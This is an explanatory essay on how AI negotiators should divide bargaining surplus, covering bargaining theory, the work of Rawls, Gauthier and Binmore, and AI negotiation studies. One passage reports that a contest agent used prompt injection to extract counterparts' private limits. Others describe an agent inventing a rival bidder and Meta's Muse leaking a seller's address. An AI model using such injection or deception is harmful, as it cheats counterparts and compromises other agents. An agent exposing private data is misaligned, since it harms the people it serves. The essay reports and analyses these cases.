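# Fairness norms and bargaining solutions as standards for AI negotiators

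## What an AI negotiator decides when it makes an offer

An AI negotiator is a computer program that exchanges offers with another party on behalf of a person or organisation. Recent ones use large language models, which learn to read and write from huge amounts of text, so they can haggle by email or chat much as a person would. Firms use them to buy supplies, and shoppers and private sellers have started to use them too. Whoever builds or instructs such a program must decide how much of the gain from a deal it should claim for its own side. Economists, psychologists and lawyers asked the same question about human bargainers long before, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

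### One car, two limits

Suppose an AI agent bargains for the seller of a used car. The seller will take no less than $8,000, and the buyer will pay no more than $10,000. The seller is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it negotiates. The buyer is the *counterpart*, whether or not the buyer also has an agent.

Each party's limit is its *reservation value*, the worst terms it would accept rather than walk away. This depends on the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if they reach no deal. For example, the seller may already have an $8,000 offer from a dealer, and the buyer may have seen a similar car elsewhere. If a second dealer offers $8,700, the seller's reservation value rises to $8,700, although nothing about the car or the buyer has changed.

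With the original limits, a sale creates a *surplus* of $2,000, which is the two parties' combined gain compared with no deal. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 8,000 and the buyer gains 10,000 − *p*, which add up to $2,000 whatever the price. At $8,500, for instance, the seller gains $500 and the buyer gains $1,500.

Negotiators usually keep their reservation values to themselves, and Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how much an agent can lose by revealing one. Liu simulated consumer negotiations over things like refunds, bills and private sales, with a scripted counterpart that reacts to whatever the agent reveals. A simple rule-following agent won, on average, 70% of the available gain. When Liu added a single sentence in which the agent stated its principal's limit, the figure fell to zero, because the scripted counterpart offers exactly that limit and doesn't move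 from it. Real counterparts often bargain less hard, and Liu notes that today's language models frequently fail to exploit a limit they have learned.

### Why "get me a good deal" does not fix the price

Every price between $8,000 and $10,000 leaves both parties better off than no deal, but changing the price within that range only moves money from one party to the other. If the price rises from $8,900 to $9,100, the seller gains $200 and the buyer loses $200. Economists usually test for waste with Pareto efficiency, which an outcome satisfies if no alternative would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Every price in the range meets this standard, so a negotiator cannot use efficiency to choose among them.

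Both parties have an interest in completing the sale, since both lose if the talks fail. An agent that holds out for $9,900 is claiming nearly all of the surplus and risks losing the buyer. The parties' interests would also conflict less if they were discussing a delivery date or a set of winter tyres as well, because one of them might value these more than the other.

Suppose the seller tells the agent to "get me a good deal". If the seller's reservation value is $8,000, then $8,400 and $9,600 are both good deals. Some sellers mean "as much money as possible", but a seller who is dealing with a neighbour, or who wants the car gone by Friday, may well mean something else. Even a seller who wants the highest possible price has not told the agent how much risk of losing the sale to take, or whether it may invent a rival bidder.

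A stricter instruction, such as "Don't go below $8,000," rules out bad deals but doesn't help the agent choose among the good ones. The loyalty test in Liu's benchmark has the same limit. It counts a breach only when the agent agrees to terms worse than the principal's reservation value, so an agent would pass whether it sold the car for $8,000 or $10,000. Liu reports the surplus separately.

Some agents fail even at this minimum. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a simulated buyer who hoped to pay $500 for an iPhone that usually sells for $1,000. The buyer's agent agreed to pay $900, a failure of competence that can't be excused on any view of fairness.

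If the instructions do not specify how to divide the surplus, the model's own habits will determine the split. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, using nine models from three companies. A buyer who knew the state of demand and a seller who did not had to agree on a quantity and a payment. All the models had the same instructions. When each model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. In the car sale, those shares would mean prices of $9,200, $9,000 and $8,600. The comparison is loose, because the experiment involved hidden information and costly delay, which the car sale so far does not. Still, a $600 spread that no principal asked for is large on a $2,000 surplus.

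The same experiment found that principals can influence the division. The strongest influence was the patience figure in each agent's prompt, which set how much value the agent lost with every round of delay. These figures explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experimental design produced. Few car sellers are likely to recognise a patience setting as a decision about how to treat the buyer.

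Similar differences appear when the counterpart is a simulated supplier. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has language models run an online business and measures, among other things, how much of each bargaining range a model keeps when it buys stock. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the most, 81%, and Kimi K2.6 the least, 60%; a model that accepted the opening quote would have kept 50%. Only 73 of the 12,060 completed sessions that the benchmark classes as honest ended without a deal, so the models differed almost entirely in the terms they got rather than in whether they reached a deal.

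### Three candidate standards

If someone is to choose the division deliberately, there are three broad standards on offer.

An agent can maximise, which means getting as much for its principal as it legally can. When selling the car, it tries to work out the most the buyer would pay, which is $10,000, and to settle just below that.

An AI negotiator can aim for a division of the surplus that a rule defines in advance as fair. An equal split, for example, puts the price at $9,000. Judging a deal by how it divides the surplus is called *outcome fairness*.

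Alternatively, an AI negotiator can follow rules of fair conduct, such as not lying or inventing deadlines, and accept whatever price results. Under this standard, called *procedural fairness*, a deal's fairness depends on how the parties negotiated, regardless of how they divided the gains.

The standards can lead to different judgments of the same deal. Suppose the buyer is holding at $8,600, the seller's agent falsely claims that someone else has offered more, and the buyer goes up to $9,000. That price is exactly an equal split, but the agent cheated to get it. A maximiser would ask only whether the law forbids the lie and why the agent stopped at $9,000. Now suppose the agent says nothing false and simply waits while a nervous buyer climbs to $9,900. The agent has behaved honestly, but the price is far from an equal split because the seller gets 95% of the surplus.

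These standards also require different knowledge. To split the surplus equally, the agent must know the buyer's reservation value, which the buyer has good reason to hide. An agent trying to maximise its own share also wants to know that value, but can work from a guess. An agent following rules of conduct doesn't need to estimate the buyer's limit, though somebody has to write the rules and decide, for instance, whether silence about a faulty gearbox counts as a lie.

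### Where AI agents negotiate in 2026

AI negotiation is most established in procurement, where companies buy from their suppliers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reported in July that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale and that the resulting terms are binding. Walmart uses agents from Pactum. According to MH&L News' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, the system agrees restocking terms without human approval for some low-margin goods that Walmart buys often. Liang and Xu list Boeing and BP among the large buyers whose procurement negotiations run through similar services. Vertice (2026), a vendor, said in September that its agent for software purchases had negotiated $500 million of spending in more than 4,000 negotiations.

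Much of this negotiation did not happen before. Procurement Magazine's (2026) interview feature on Pactum reports that companies do not negotiate with the vast majority of their suppliers because they lack the staff. AI agents make these negotiations cheap to start. In 2023, Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reported Pactum's own figures of negotiations with 2,000 suppliers at once and an average saving of 3% for Walmart. That saving might come out of the suppliers' share or from terms that cost them little, such as a different payment date, and the average does not separate the two. The Procurement Magazine feature adds that 80% of Walmart's suppliers preferred the experience and considered the outcome fair. This is the vendor's account of its own product, and it is unclear what the suppliers were comparing the outcome with.

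Consumer agents are at an earlier stage, and most of them search and buy at the listed price. The disputes so far concern whether they may access shopping sites. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon and two co-authors, 2026) recounts the dispute over Perplexity's Comet, a browser that can place orders on Amazon for its user. A federal judge blocked it, but in August an appeals court vacated that order, reasoning that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. The underlying case continues. eBay's user agreement prohibits agents that place orders without human review. By November, the company had also begun to block some outside agents even from browsing, as Apetrei (2026) reported in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse*.

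Private sellers have agents too. FishBargain bargains for people who sell on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. Marketplaces where agents represent both sides are still mostly experimental. The best known is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees.

### Who is on the other side

These uses fall into three settings, and a standard that suits one may not suit another.

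People bargaining with an AI agent may not know that it is an AI. Zack Giacomelli texted "Quinn" at a Toronto dealership about selling back a 2021 BMW. Quinn offered $27,162.79, exactly what Giacomelli still owed on the car loan, according to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026). When he asked for $28,000, Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable", according to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*. An employee then phoned to say that Quinn was a chatbot and the offer was void, since the car was worth closer to $20,000. The chatbot had apparently mistaken the loan balance for the price to pay, so it was bargaining without a sound estimate of its principal's reservation value. After CBC News enquired, the dealership reinstated the original offer, and it now leaves buyback offers to human staff.

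An AI negotiator can also influence how people negotiate, and it can harm them in ways that a fair price doesn't fix. In *Brave new procurement deals*, a 2025 experiment in the *Journal of Purchasing and Supply Management*, people playing suppliers chatted with a purchasing bot. When the bot's instructions made it competitive, the suppliers' language became more like the bot's and more insistent and intimidating. Kinchlow (2026), in *Meta AI Shares Seller's Address*, reported that in September 2026 Meta's agent Muse arranged a sale on Facebook Marketplace and gave out the pickup address, and the buyer then turned up unexpectedly.

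The largest body of evidence on negotiation between AI agents comes from a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025). Entrants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents, which then took part in over 180,000 negotiations about a chair, a tenancy and a job. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, summarises the results: aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal, but they ended in impasse more often, while warm agents kept the other side negotiating. One of the agents most successful at claiming value tried to make its counterparts reveal private information through prompt injection, which means putting text in a message that the other agent mistakes for an instruction. In the car sale, this would mean getting the buyer's agent to print "$10,000" on request. A human buyer would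 probably find the request strange, so rules of conduct written for people may not cover this tactic.

In the third setting, the AI advises and a human bargains. Digital Watch's *AI chatbots begin to bargain on our behalf* notes that jobseekers ask chatbots for salary scripts. Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement start-up Lio, described a more extensive professional version in an October interview, which 鲍 covered for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. Lio's agent proposes a move in each round, and a person approves it. In talks over very large contracts, it gives the human negotiators facts as they speak. For example, if a supplier demands 10% more because oil has gone up 10%, the system shows them that oil-based materials make up only 30% of the part.

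However, a system that starts by advising may later bargain on its own. Keil says that customers start by checking every round and then, as they come to trust the system, let it negotiate alone, first over a few thousand dollars and eventually over hundreds of thousands. While customers are still checking, the principal applies the fairness standard. If the agent suggests asking $9,600 for the car and the seller finds that greedy, the seller can ask for $9,000 instead.

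## The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions

Splitting the $2,000 equally seems to give the natural fair price for the car, but many deals are less simple. The parties may get different amounts of use from what they are dividing, and then there is more than one way to treat them equally. Since 1950, economists have worked on such cases by looking for a *bargaining solution*, a rule that uses the set of possible deals and the disagreement point to pick one outcome. The three best-known rules look like precise definitions of outcome fairness, though some leading experts on them deny that they concern fairness at all.

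### What goes into a bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, reduced a negotiation to a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set, *S*, contains a pair of payoffs for every deal the parties could make. The disagreement point, *d*, is the pair of payoffs they get if they make no deal. The solution depends only on *S* and *d*, not on who the parties are or what they are trading. Kıbrıs (2008) notes in a survey of the field, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, that critics have objected to this feature.

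The payoffs are utilities, numbers that an analyst infers from the gambles a person would accept. If someone finds $40 for certain exactly as good as a coin toss between $100 and nothing, then the utility of $40 is halfway between the utilities of $0 and $100 for that person. The zero and the unit of each person's scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Without a way to compare two people's scales, an analyst therefore can't conclude that a person who gains 10 has gained more than a person who gains 5.

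A deal needs both parties' consent, so either party can bring about *d* by refusing. Theorists usually assume that at least one deal would make both parties better off than *d*, and that *S* is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Convexity is a reasonable assumption because the parties can agree to a lottery. In Kıbrıs's example, a couple choosing between the park and the cinema can toss a coin, and each person's expected payoff is then the average of their payoffs from the two outings.

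### One hall, 120 days

Suppose a film company and a dance school can lease a hall together for 120 days. The owner won't lease it to either of them alone, so without a deal both gain nothing. A day in the hall earns the film company $1,000, but it has work for only 100 days. A day earns the school $500. The lease forbids them to pay each other for days. If *u*₁ is the film company's gain and *u*₂ the school's, both in thousands of dollars, the possible deals satisfy *u*₁ + 2*u*₂ ≤ 120 and *u*₁ ≤ 100, and the disagreement point is (0, 0).

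The Nash solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two gains, (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂). If the film company gets *x* days, the product is *x*(120 − *x*)/2, which is largest at *x* = 60. The company gains 60 and the school 30.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule. It starts from the most each party could gain without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. These maximum gains are 100 for the film company and 60 for the school. The solution is the best deal that gives each party the same fraction of its maximum. Here that fraction is about 54.5%, so the film company gains 54.5 and the school gains 32.7.

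The egalitarian solution is the best deal in which the gains themselves are equal. It gives each party 40.

| Rule | Film company's days | School's days | Film company's gain | School's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 54.5 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 32.7 | 87.3 |
| Egalitarian | 40 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Largest total | 100 | 20 | 100 | 10 | 110 |

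Under the Nash solution, the parties happen to get equal numbers of days. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them equal fractions of their best possible results, and the egalitarian solution gives them equal profits. The utilitarian rule, which maximises total profit, leaves the school with 20 days because the film company makes more money from each day.

In the car sale, all three solutions give a price of $9,000. The Nash product, (*p* − 8,000)(10,000 − *p*), is largest at that price. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, which is $2,000 for both, so their gains are equal, as the egalitarian solution requires. Maximising the total gain does not determine a price, since the total is $2,000 whatever the price. The three solutions agree here because utility is assumed to be linear in money, meaning that each extra dollar is worth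 as much to a party as the last. Nash thought this a fair approximation in many cases, and showed that each bargainer then makes the same money profit.

The three solutions would also agree about the hall if the lease allowed payments. All three would have the film company take 100 days and pay the school $45,000, leaving each with $55,000. That deal also has the largest total. Most deals that AI agents now negotiate include a price, so the differences between the solutions will often matter less in practice than in theory.

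### What the axioms require and why they clash

Nash derived the product rule from four properties, or axioms, that a solution should have, and proved that no other rule has them all. The outcome must be Pareto efficient. If the problem is symmetric, so that it looks the same after the parties trade places, they must gain equally. Stretching one party's utility scale or shifting its zero must leave the deal unchanged, a property called scale invariance. The fourth axiom, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires that if the parties would choose a certain deal from a large set, they still choose it after some of the other deals become unavailable.

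The hall example shows how the proof works. If we first ignore the film company's 100-day limit and double the school's numbers, the possible deals are all the pairs of gains that add up to 120 or less. This set is symmetric, so by efficiency and symmetry the solution is (60, 60). Scale invariance lets us undo the doubling, which gives (60, 30). Restoring the limit removes only deals in which the film company gains more than 100. Since (60, 30) is still available, it remains the solution by independence of irrelevant alternatives.

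That last step does not hold for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Without the limit, the film company could gain up to 120, and giving each party an equal fraction of its maximum, 120 or 60, would also lead to (60, 30). With the limit, the school's gain rises to 32.7. The school benefits because the film company has no use for the last 20 days, although neither solution would have given the company those days. It is hard to say whether this is unreasonable. One could argue that a party gives up more by settling for 60 when it might have had 120 than when it might have had 100.

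Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the fourth axiom with *individual monotonicity*, which requires that a party not end up worse off when new deals become possible and the other party's best possible gain stays the same.

The Nash solution can violate it. Suppose the school used to earn less per day from short stays. With 70 days or more it earned $500 a day, but each day below 70 cost it $700, so 20 days earned it nothing. The Nash solution gives the school 70 days and a gain of 35. Then the school finds a way to make short courses pay as well as long ones, which brings back the original example. It now earns at least as much as before from any number of days, and the film company's best possible gain is still 100. Yet the Nash solution cuts the school to 60 days and a gain of 30, because the school now loses less from giving up a day and the product of gains is larger when it gives up ten.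 Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, both parties benefit slightly from the same improvement: the school's gain rises from 32.3 to 32.7 and the film company's from 53.8 to 54.5.

Independence makes distant deals irrelevant as long as the chosen one remains available, but the rule that monotonicity leads to depends on the most each party could get, which may be far from any deal they would make. Each axiom singles out one rule when combined with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. The two rules choose different deals in the hall example, so no rule can satisfy both axioms along with those three properties.

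Giving up scale invariance removes the conflict. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) examined rules that do this, which depend on comparing one person's utility with another's. In the hall example, the egalitarian solution picks the equal-gain deal (40, 40) whether or not the film company has a 100-day limit, and whether or not short courses pay. It also satisfies strong monotonicity, which means that nobody loses when new deals become possible. Kalai–Smorodinsky fails this stricter test, since lifting the film company's limit would take the school from 32.7 to 30. In Kıbrıs's statement of the theorem, the egalitarian solution is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry, a weak form of efficiency, and independence from where each scale has its zero.

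The egalitarian solution is only weakly efficient because equal gains can leave something unused. If the school had students for only 60 days, the solution would be (30, 30), even though the film company could use another 30 days without making the school worse off.

The more serious drawback is that the egalitarian solution requires comparing the two parties' scales. Doubling the numbers on the school's scale doesn't change its preferences, but it moves the egalitarian deal from 80 days for the school to 60. Someone has to decide what counts as an equal gain. In commerce, gains are usually measured in money, and the economist Barry Nalebuff's advice to split the pie equally is the egalitarian solution measured in dollars. It treats a thousand dollars as the same gain for a film company and a dance school, which may be a sensible convention but is still a moral choice.

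### Caution and better offers

Suppose Ana and Ben have $100 to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. Ana's utility is linear in money. Ben's is the square root of money, so he is cautious about risk and values $25 for certain just as much as a coin toss between $100 and nothing.

If Ben gets *x* dollars, the Nash solution maximises (100 − *x*)√*x*, which gives him $33.30. For Kalai–Smorodinsky, the best possible gains are 100 for Ana and √100, or 10, for Ben. Setting (100 − *x*)/100 equal to √*x*/10 gives Ben $38.20. Under both rules, Ben gets less because he is averse to risk. Kıbrıs reports that, in general, a party does better under either solution when its opponent becomes more averse to risk.

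The egalitarian solution depends on how we measure Ben's utility. If we use √*x* unscaled, it rises so slowly that Ben needs $90.50 to match Ana's gain of 9.5. If we rescale it so that $100 is worth 100 to both of them, Ben gets $38.20. If equal gains mean equal dollars, he gets $50.

Ben would plausibly settle for less because he is more afraid of ending up with nothing, but it is much harder to justify giving him less. People who would be badly hurt by losing a deal often have little money. A retailer whose software bargains with 2,000 suppliers at once would barely notice one failed deal, while a supplier that depends on the contract would suffer badly, and under the Nash solution that difference alone would shift the terms towards the retailer. Ben also has a reason to hide his caution, and if he and Ana both bargain as though they were indifferent to risk, the Nash solution returns to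 $50 each.

Outside options can move the split even further. Suppose Ben is as relaxed about risk as Ana, and Ana has an offer of $40 from somebody else. The disagreement point becomes (40, 0), so a deal creates a surplus of $60. All three solutions divide that surplus equally, which leaves Ana with $70 and Ben with $30. In the car sale, the second dealer's offer of $8,700 would raise the midpoint from $9,000 to $9,350.

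### Offers, counteroffers and patience

The axioms describe an outcome but do not explain how two self-interested people would reach it. Ariel Rubinstein explained this in 1982 with a model of haggling, which *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out and extends.

Ana proposes a division of the $100. Ben can accept it, or reject it and make his own proposal in the next round. They alternate until someone accepts. Each round of delay multiplies the value of any deal by a discount factor δ, such as 0.9. A threat counts only if the person making it would want to carry it out when the time came. Economists call an outcome that meets this condition at every stage a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

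Let *x* be what the proposer gets. If Ben rejects Ana's offer, he becomes the proposer and gets *x* one round later, which is worth δ*x* to him now. He will accept δ*x* or more, and Ana has no reason to offer more than δ*x*. So *x* = 100 − δ*x*, which gives *x* = 100/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9, Ana asks for about $52.60 and Ben accepts the remaining $47.40 straight away. Ana can't do better by swearing to refuse anything under $90, because Ben knows that she would take a smaller amount rather than wait.

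The advantage of going first shrinks as the rounds get shorter. With δ at 0.99, the split is $50.25 to $49.75. As the time between offers approaches zero, the split depends only on the parties' patience. If Ana's gains lose value twice as fast as Ben's, she gets a third of the money and he gets two thirds. This limit is a weighted Nash solution that gives the more patient party more weight, and it is the ordinary Nash solution when the parties are equally patient. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the prompts gave AI agents this kind of bargaining power by setting their patience, which explained much of the variation between agents.

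Small changes to the model can overturn the result. If each round costs the parties a fixed sum instead of a percentage, and Ana's cost is lower than Ben's, she takes the whole $100 when she makes the first offer. Binmore and his co-authors show that if the parties can only divide a dollar into whole cents, and δ is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. Two programs that swap offers within seconds lose almost nothing by waiting, so the model may barely narrow the range of divisions they could reach.

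Economists have often used an outside offer as the disagreement point in the Nash formula, which is how Ana got $70 when she had a $40 offer. In Rubinstein's model she would get about $50. Ben knows that she won't give up $50 to take $40, so her threat to leave isn't credible. If the other offer were $60, she would get only $60. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two predictions in the laboratory, and the one from Rubinstein's model performed well compared with the traditional one.

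Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, study one version of the game in which both parties prefer to agree sooner and another in which the talks may collapse after any rejected offer. Both versions lead to the Nash solution, but with different disagreement points. If the risk is a collapse that would leave both parties with their alternatives, Ana's $40 belongs in the formula and the $70 is right. If the only pressure is delay, the formula should instead use what each party receives while the talks continue.

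This could make a $500 difference to the car seller. Suppose keeping the car is worth $7,000 to the seller and the dealer's offer of $8,000 will still be there next month. If delay is the only pressure to agree, the even split starts from $7,000 and gives a price of $8,500. The dealer's offer then only sets a minimum price, which $8,500 already exceeds. An agent that knows only its principal's reservation value can't tell which of these situations it is in.

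### A standard of fairness or a forecast of power

Rubinstein's model does not refer to fairness. Two equally patient egoists reach the midpoint because neither can outlast the other. Nash's original paper can be read as describing how people bargain or as prescribing a fair outcome, since Nash wrote of a "fair bargain" but explained the symmetry axiom as equality of bargaining skill. Kıbrıs explains that we should judge a solution by how well it matches real negotiations when we use it to describe bargaining, and by whether its results are desirable when we use it to arbitrate.

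Philosophers took up the second use early. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, Richard Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem. His 1954 lecture, published as Braithwaite (1955), *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, is about two neighbours who disturb each other. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. Braithwaite started from Nash's bargaining problem, added a geometrical construction of his own, and concluded that Matthew should play on 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's. Matthew gets more evenings because he prefers both of them playing at once to silence, while Luke prefers silence, so Luke suffers more if they fail to agree.

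John Rawls objected to this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Matthew gets more evenings because he has a threat advantage, and Rawls held that dividing things by threat advantage is not a conception of justice. Rawls thought Braithwaite lacked a morally acceptable starting point. He proposed the "original position", in which people choose principles without knowing which place in society they will occupy. Someone who might be either Luke or Matthew has no reason to reward the one who minds the noise less.

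All three solutions are open to this objection, since they all measure gains from the disagreement point. Suppose Ana can credibly threaten to post false reviews that would cost Ben $20 if he refuses a deal. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (0, −20). Dividing the gains equally from there gives Ana $60 and Ben $40, so Ana gets $10 more than she would have without the threat.

David Gauthier tried to correct the starting point in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) while still deriving morality from a rational bargain. Each party first claims the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than at the start. Both then make concessions, which Gauthier measures as a fraction of each party's claimed gain over its starting position. They settle where the larger concession is as small as possible. With two parties, this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In the hall example, the film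 company and the school each concede 45.5% of their claimed gains, while under the Nash solution the company would concede 40% and the school 50%.

Gauthier adapts a proviso from John Locke that nobody may bring into the bargaining an advantage gained by making the other party worse off. In one of his examples, masters offer to free their slaves in return for continued service. Once the coercion has stopped, the former slaves have no reason to keep a bargain whose terms depended on it.

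Gauthier's proviso rules out the advantage Ana gained from false reviews and returns her to $50. It doesn't affect her $40 offer from somebody else, because she didn't get that at Ben's expense. Outside options like this are the kind of advantage that matters most in ordinary commerce. A buyer with ten other suppliers harms nobody by having them, but a supplier with only one customer still starts from a weak position. Anyone who thinks the supplier's weakness is mere bad luck and shouldn't affect the terms needs a stronger principle than Gauthier's.

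Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, attacks the attempt to find ethics in these formulas. He accepts that the Nash solution has no merit as an ethical concept, because ethical judgments require comparing one person's gains with another's and Nash's axioms exclude such comparisons. He treats the solution as a prediction of what self-interested people would agree to under ideal conditions, and says "the only issue is whether the result is accurate".

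Binmore criticizes Gauthier more harshly. He argues that measuring a concession as a fraction of a claim must be justified by how people actually bargain, and he finds no such justification. Hervé Moulin designed a game in which rational players arrive at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but it opens with an auction of probabilities and requires a referee to run a lottery, which Binmore considers unnatural. He also finds Gauthier's proviso ad hoc, because he thinks the starting point should follow from the parties' circumstances, not from a theorist's choice. Gauthier had dismissed as idle any threats that rational bargainers would never carry out. Binmore replies that the terms of a deal depend on what would happen without one, even if the parties always agree. His reply is convincing as a point about prediction, but it does not answer Rawls, who never denied that threats work.

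Rawls and Binmore disagree less about the Nash solution than they appear to, since neither regards division by bargaining strength as justice. Binmore describes morality as a system of rules for selecting and sustaining equilibria, which are situations where no one can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The car sale has many equilibria. If the seller will accept no less than $9,300 and the buyer will pay no more, neither can gain by moving alone, and the same is true of every other price between their limits. With a shared norm of equal division, both know where to settle, and neither loses by following the norm as long as the other does too. Binmore (2007) later argued that everyday fairness norms share a deep structure, which Rawls's original position captures in a stylised form.

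Some designers of AI negotiators nevertheless treat the Nash solution as a moral target. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, hold that a trustworthy agent must give each party at least its outside option and match the Nash solution. Their system proposes payoffs by refining random numbers step by step, with a penalty that steers them towards the Nash solution. It scored 99.45% for Nash efficiency on artificial problems and 54.24% on CaSiNo, a collection of human negotiations. They say in their abstract that the Nash solution maximises joint surplus, but in the hall example it yields a total of 90 when 110 is possible.

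Even a system with a perfect score would still be open to Rawls's objection, because it takes each party's disagreement payoff as given. The second dealer's offer would raise its target price for the car from $9,000 to $9,350, and its designers would have to count both prices as fair.

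## Using a bargaining solution when values are hidden or standards differ

The agent selling the car can't aim for the $9,000 midpoint without knowing the buyer's limit, and if it asks, the buyer has a reason to understate it. Suppose the two agents agree to state their principals' limits, which are really $8,000 for the seller and $10,000 for the buyer, and trade at the midpoint. If both are honest, the price is $9,000. If the buyer's agent says $9,400 instead, the price falls to $8,700 and the buyer saves $300. The seller's agent can also lie, and claiming a limit of $8,600 against an honest buyer raises the price to $9,300. But if the seller's agent claims $9,300 and the buyer's agent claims $9,100, no price satisfies both claims, and they lose a sale that would have made their principals $2,000 better off in total.

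### How much trade the lying costs

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this game, now called a double auction, in 1983. The buyer submits a bid and the seller an ask, each without seeing the other's. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise they don't trade. In the simplest version, each party knows its own limit but only that the other's is equally likely to fall anywhere in a certain range.

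A buyer who bids a dollar more is slightly more likely to trade, but pays 50 cents more in every trade that would have happened anyway. Sellers face the same trade-off in reverse. If the range runs from 0 to 1, then in one equilibrium a buyer with limit *v* bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and a seller with limit *c* asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4. The bid reaches the ask only if *v* − *c* is at least 1/4, so every trade with a surplus smaller than a quarter of the range fails.

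For the car, suppose each limit could be anywhere from $7,000 to $11,000. The seller, whose limit is $8,000, asks $8,667. The buyer, whose limit is $10,000, bids $9,333, and they trade at $9,000. A buyer with a limit of $8,900 would bid only $8,600, and the sale would fail despite a surplus of $900. Half of all pairs could gain from trading, but only 28% of all pairs do trade. The failed trades are the least valuable, so the parties still obtain about 84% of the possible gains.

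An honest agent does badly in this game. If the seller's agent asks for its true limit of $8,000 while the buyer's agent bids $9,333, the price is $8,667 and the seller gets a third of the surplus.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure secures every worthwhile trade without outside money if both limits are private and neither party can be sure that a deal is worthwhile. The theorem assumes that people take part voluntarily and report whatever serves them best. For example, neither party would gain by lying if the rules charged the buyer only the seller's limit, $8,000, and paid the seller the buyer's limit, $10,000, but somebody else would have to provide the $2,000 difference. Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that no procedure can beat the 84% in the uniform case.

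The theorem does not apply if everyone knows a deal is possible. If no seller values such a car above $8,500 and no buyer values it below $9,500, a fixed price of $9,000 sells it every time. But $9,000 will be the midpoint of the two parties' actual limits only by chance.

Language models seem to lose fewer trades than this theory predicts for rational bargainers. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain without knowing each other's limits. The copies reached a deal about 92% of the time, while the ceiling is around 74% in related theoretical models, none of which matches the experiment exactly. Prices differed from the midpoint by about 8.7% of the surplus, which would be $174 on the car. In Liang and Xu's experiment, newer models achieved about 95% of the possible surplus. They also divided it more evenly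 than theory predicts. When the buyer was more patient than the seller, it got 71%, compared with a predicted share of about 90%.

Counting on this moderation would be risky. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, with each side's limit hidden from the other. The most successful model opened far from its own limit and conceded gradually, and it won the largest share of the surplus and the most deals. The model that conceded quickly got the smallest share and the fewest deals as a buyer. Firms that choose agents by results will therefore tend to choose ones that hide their limits well.

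Making both parties reveal their limits would not guarantee an even split either. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) found that full disclosure can lead AI agents to agree more often but divide the gains less evenly. In short negotiations, disclosure increased the share of whichever agent moved first. An agent that knows its counterpart's limit may use it to find the midpoint or to push the counterpart towards that limit.

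### Agents built to find the fair point

Some researchers have built a bargaining solution into the agent and let it estimate the values it can't see. In *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, Shea and Yu (2024) trained a system to sell a used Honda and aim for the egalitarian solution, which for a single price is the midpoint between the lowest price the seller will accept and the highest the buyer will pay. Those limits were $12,500 and $13,500, so the target was $13,000.

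The buyer's limit is hidden from the system, so it estimates the surplus from the offers so far. If its last asking price was $13,500 and the buyer has offered $12,750, it treats the $750 difference as the surplus to divide. GPT-3.5 then generates five possible moves. A second network, trained by self-play, rates where each would lead, and a search procedure picks one. The training reward is highest for an equal split and negative whenever the system gets less than half.

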